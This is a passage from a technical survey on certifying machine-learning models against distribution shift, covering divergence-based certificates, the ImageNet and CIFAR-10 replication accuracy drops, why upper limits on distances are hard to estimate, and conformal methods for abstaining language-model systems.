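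Weber and colleagues compared Hellinger and Wasserstein certificates on two normal clouds of points in the plane, moving every point by the same amount so that both distances were known exactly. The Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the move grew. That certificate and another based on a Lipschitz constant also got worse for wider and deeper networks, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. But the result depends on the clouds' spread. A move of 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.18 at the standard deviation of 1 used in the comparison, but 0.98 at a standard deviation of 0.1, where the Hellinger certificate is useless.

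### Certificates since 2022

Later work has mostly improved the bound on the loss while taking the radius as given. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) extends Wasserstein certificates to losses with no Lipschitz constant. For each distance $t$, the method computes the largest rise in loss that moving any data point by at most $t$ can cause. The lowest concave curve on or above these values, evaluated at the radius, bounds the increase in risk. For example, if the loss is the square root of a data point's distance from zero, it is infinitely steep at zero and the Lipschitz bound is infinite. But moving a point by $t$ raises the loss by at most $\sqrt t$, so a radius of 0.04 adds at most 0.2 to the risk. The method is less useful for error rates, because a single correctly handled data point 0.01 from a failure makes the certificate vacuous at a radius of 0.01.

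Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, combine a Wasserstein radius with the slope bounds produced by network verification software. They claim that if only the inputs shift, the expected loss rises by at most the radius times the slope of the loss times the slope of the model. This is false as stated. A model that calls every patient healthy has a slope of zero, so by their bound its expected loss could never rise. But if a disease is more common among the old and the patient population gets older, the model makes more errors. The proof treats the probability of each label as the same at every input. Their worked example of a shift has only one input variable, which makes the Wasserstein distance between samples easy to calculate.

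Two other results concern language models. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, bound the effect of random typing errors and layout changes on a model's internal scores. They know how large these changes are because they generate them, and they distinguish this problem from distribution shift in general. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) deals with models that may decline to answer, and proves an upper bound on how much a shift can raise the expected rate at which they give wrong answers. The bound is the largest increase, over all thresholds, in the share of cases that are wrong and pass the threshold. It is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller, but measuring it requires labelled cases from Q.

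### What a fall in accuracy reveals

The easiest evidence about real distances comes from classifiers that do worse on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which Cauchois and colleagues later used to test their prediction sets. They took new pictures from the same sources as the originals, and for ImageNet from a similar period, and copied the labelling instructions. Every classifier still did worse on the new sets. The error rate of DenseNet-161, a common network, rose from 22.9% to 34.7% on ImageNet, and a Wide ResNet's rose from 4.1% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10.

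Sampling error accounts for only about one percentage point of the accuracy drop on ImageNet. If a decade of tuning models to the old test sets had caused the rest, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking of models barely changed and the most accurate ones generally lost less. Recht and colleagues therefore think the main cause is a difference between the distributions of the old and new test sets.

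The data-processing inequality turns the change in error rate into a minimum distance. For DenseNet-161, with cases labelled "error" or "correct",

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\;\ge\;0.347\log\frac{0.347}{0.229}+0.653\log\frac{0.653}{0.771}\;\approx\;0.144-0.108\;=\;0.036\text{ nats}.$$

Each classifier's change in error rate gives a lower limit on the same distance, and the highest limit is the most informative. On CIFAR-10, the best network's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, which implies a distance of at least 0.018 nats. The error rate of an older method based on random features rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, which gives a lower limit of 0.053 nats before allowing for sampling error, about three times the limit from the best network.

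Even the highest limit may be far below the true distance, because the pictures may also differ in ways that don't change any error rate.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a flaw in how the new pictures were matched to the old. Recht and colleagues had matched them by *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who agree that a picture fits its label, which they estimated from only about ten annotators per picture. The pool of candidates contained more pictures with doubtful labels than ImageNet did, so a new picture's high score was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each picture, selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point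 fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

If DenseNet-161's error rate had risen by only 3.6 points, the minimum distance would be about 0.0035 nats, a tenth of the original figure. Noise in one measurement seems to account for most of the fall in accuracy, even though the researchers had taken great care to prevent a shift, but correcting for it doesn't reduce the distance between the actual test sets. The researchers had seen how much the choice of pictures matters, since average accuracy on three test sets from the same pool ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it. People who declare a radius based on how similar two situations seem can easily make the same mistake.

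### Why upper limits are hard

A certificate requires an upper limit on the distance, but the usual ways of estimating f-divergences give lower ones. Setting $\lambda=1$ in the KL dual and rearranging gives, for any bounded function $g$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^g].$$

The right-hand side reaches the true distance only as $g$ approaches the logarithm of $q/p$. An analyst can train a network $g$ to maximize the right-hand side, then check the result on fresh samples. A better network gives a larger lower bound on the distance, but nobody knows how much a still better one would raise the bound.

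A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart has the same limitation. If it is right on 60% of 10,000 fresh cases, half from each distribution, then the total variation distance is at least 0.18, at 95% confidence. If it is right only half the time, the distance may be small or the classifier may be poor. Suppose every request in deployment carries an account number whose last digit is a valid checksum, while the account numbers in the tests are random. A valid checksum then occurs in 10% of tests and 100% of deployment cases, so the total variation distance is 0.90. A classifier that hasn't learned the checksum rule can't use this difference to tell the samples apart.

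Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because the samples may not contain the information. Let P be uniform on a trillion outcomes and Q uniform on half of them, chosen at random. The KL distance is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. But 10,000 cases from each distribution will almost certainly contain no outcome twice, so they look like two samples from P. Someone who doesn't know which half Q covers can detect a difference only when outcomes start to repeat, which takes about a million cases. Images and text have vastly more possible outcomes, so collecting enough cases is infeasible. Weber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that estimating f-divergences for practical problems was still largely unsolved, and this example shows that no solution can work without assumptions about P and Q.

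Wasserstein distances have the opposite problem. The distance between two samples tends to exceed the true distance because each sample leaves gaps. In the 100-dimensional cube, two samples of a million cases from the same uniform distribution are at least 0.431 apart on average, although the true distance is zero. Adding allowances for sampling error gives a valid upper limit, but it will be far too high to be useful.

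*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an algorithm that checks for shift without estimating the full distance between distributions. It takes an unlabelled sample from deployment and tests whether the moments (averages of products of the input features) are close to those in training. If they are, the algorithm can bound the error for certain classes of network. The proof approximates each network by a polynomial whose average depends only on the moments, so the test can ignore differences that don't affect those averages. But because the sample is unlabelled, the test can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Such changes were the main cause of most large losses of accuracy in census and traffic data.

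All these methods also need cases from Q, and before deployment there are none.

### Useful radii and measured distances

Suppose a buyer considers a certificate useful if it guarantees a failure rate of 10% or lower. A system that fails on 1% of cases under P can then have a KL radius of up to 0.14 nats, and one that fails on 5% can have a radius of only 0.021 nats. The table compares these radii with four real differences between data sets. For the schools, Gardner and colleagues reported a 34.5-point fall in accuracy, so the total variation distance is at least 0.345. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation, which here gives a minimum of 0.24 nats.

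| Shift | Source | KL distance, at least | Certificate if 1% fail under P, at least | Certificate if 5% fail under P, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet | Recht and colleagues | 0.037 nats | 4.7% | 12% |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues | 0.053 nats | 5.7% | 13% |
| Unsupported requests rise from 6.25% to 18.18% | *Available Guardrails* (2026) | 0.083 nats | 7.2% | 16% |
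| Pupils at other schools | Gardner and colleagues | 0.24 nats | 14% | 26% |

The system with the 1% failure rate could have a useful certificate for the first three shifts, but only if the true distances are close to their minimums, which nobody has shown. The system with the 5% failure rate can't have one for any of them.

Rare disasters could become much worse even if the distance were provably tiny. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives an example in which costs under P follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so one case in a million costs more than 13.8. If two cases in a million instead come from a copy of the distribution shifted upwards by 23.8, the KL distance is at most 0.00003 nats and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00005, but the cost exceeded in one case in a million rises to at least 23.8. Bounds on the average loss stay valid, but they are little help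 to an operator who worries about the worst case in a million.

### Shifts that the methods can handle today

A change in class proportions is the easiest shift to measure, because an operator can calculate the distance directly from the proportions. They can also detect the shift with a simple test. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a chi-square test on a model's predicted labels caught 95–99% of such shifts, while detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the inputs missed them.

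Correcting for the change can, however, leave more requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* studies systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. When the share of requests that a system was not built for rose to 30%, only 75% of its answers under the old settings were correct. Reweighting the old cases to the exact new proportions brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

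Shifts in the mix of known groups are also manageable, as with GroupDRO, because an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for each group holds for every mixture of them. But testing each group separately takes much more data. With ten groups, 1,000 test cases in each and a 1% observed failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 6.1% for every group at 95% joint confidence. With 10,000 cases in each group, the limit is 2.6%.

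When data drifts slowly, an operator who learns the outcomes can keep adjusting the system. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared a fixed threshold for answering with one that adapts over time. Under gradual drift, the fixed threshold broke its risk limit in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1. When difficult examples were made up to three times as common, violations rose from 8% to 56% of settings with the fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with the adaptive one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested another sequential method on medical and mathematical questions arranged in difficult orders, for example with the easy ones first. On some of these sequences, several standard methods broke their limit in all ten runs, while the new method never broke its limit on any sequence. These tests only reordered a fixed set of questions, so they included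 no new kinds.

Adaptation did not help with an abrupt switch to another data set. Both thresholds in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* exceeded the 10% risk limit in 14 of 16 runs. The models' underlying risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, and the few runs that met the limit did so by declining to answer almost everything.

Even a small change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is hard to repair. In *Available Guardrails*, when such a change affected 5% of cases, recalibrating on new labels restored the system's precision but roughly halved the share of requests it answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was also slow, since 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.
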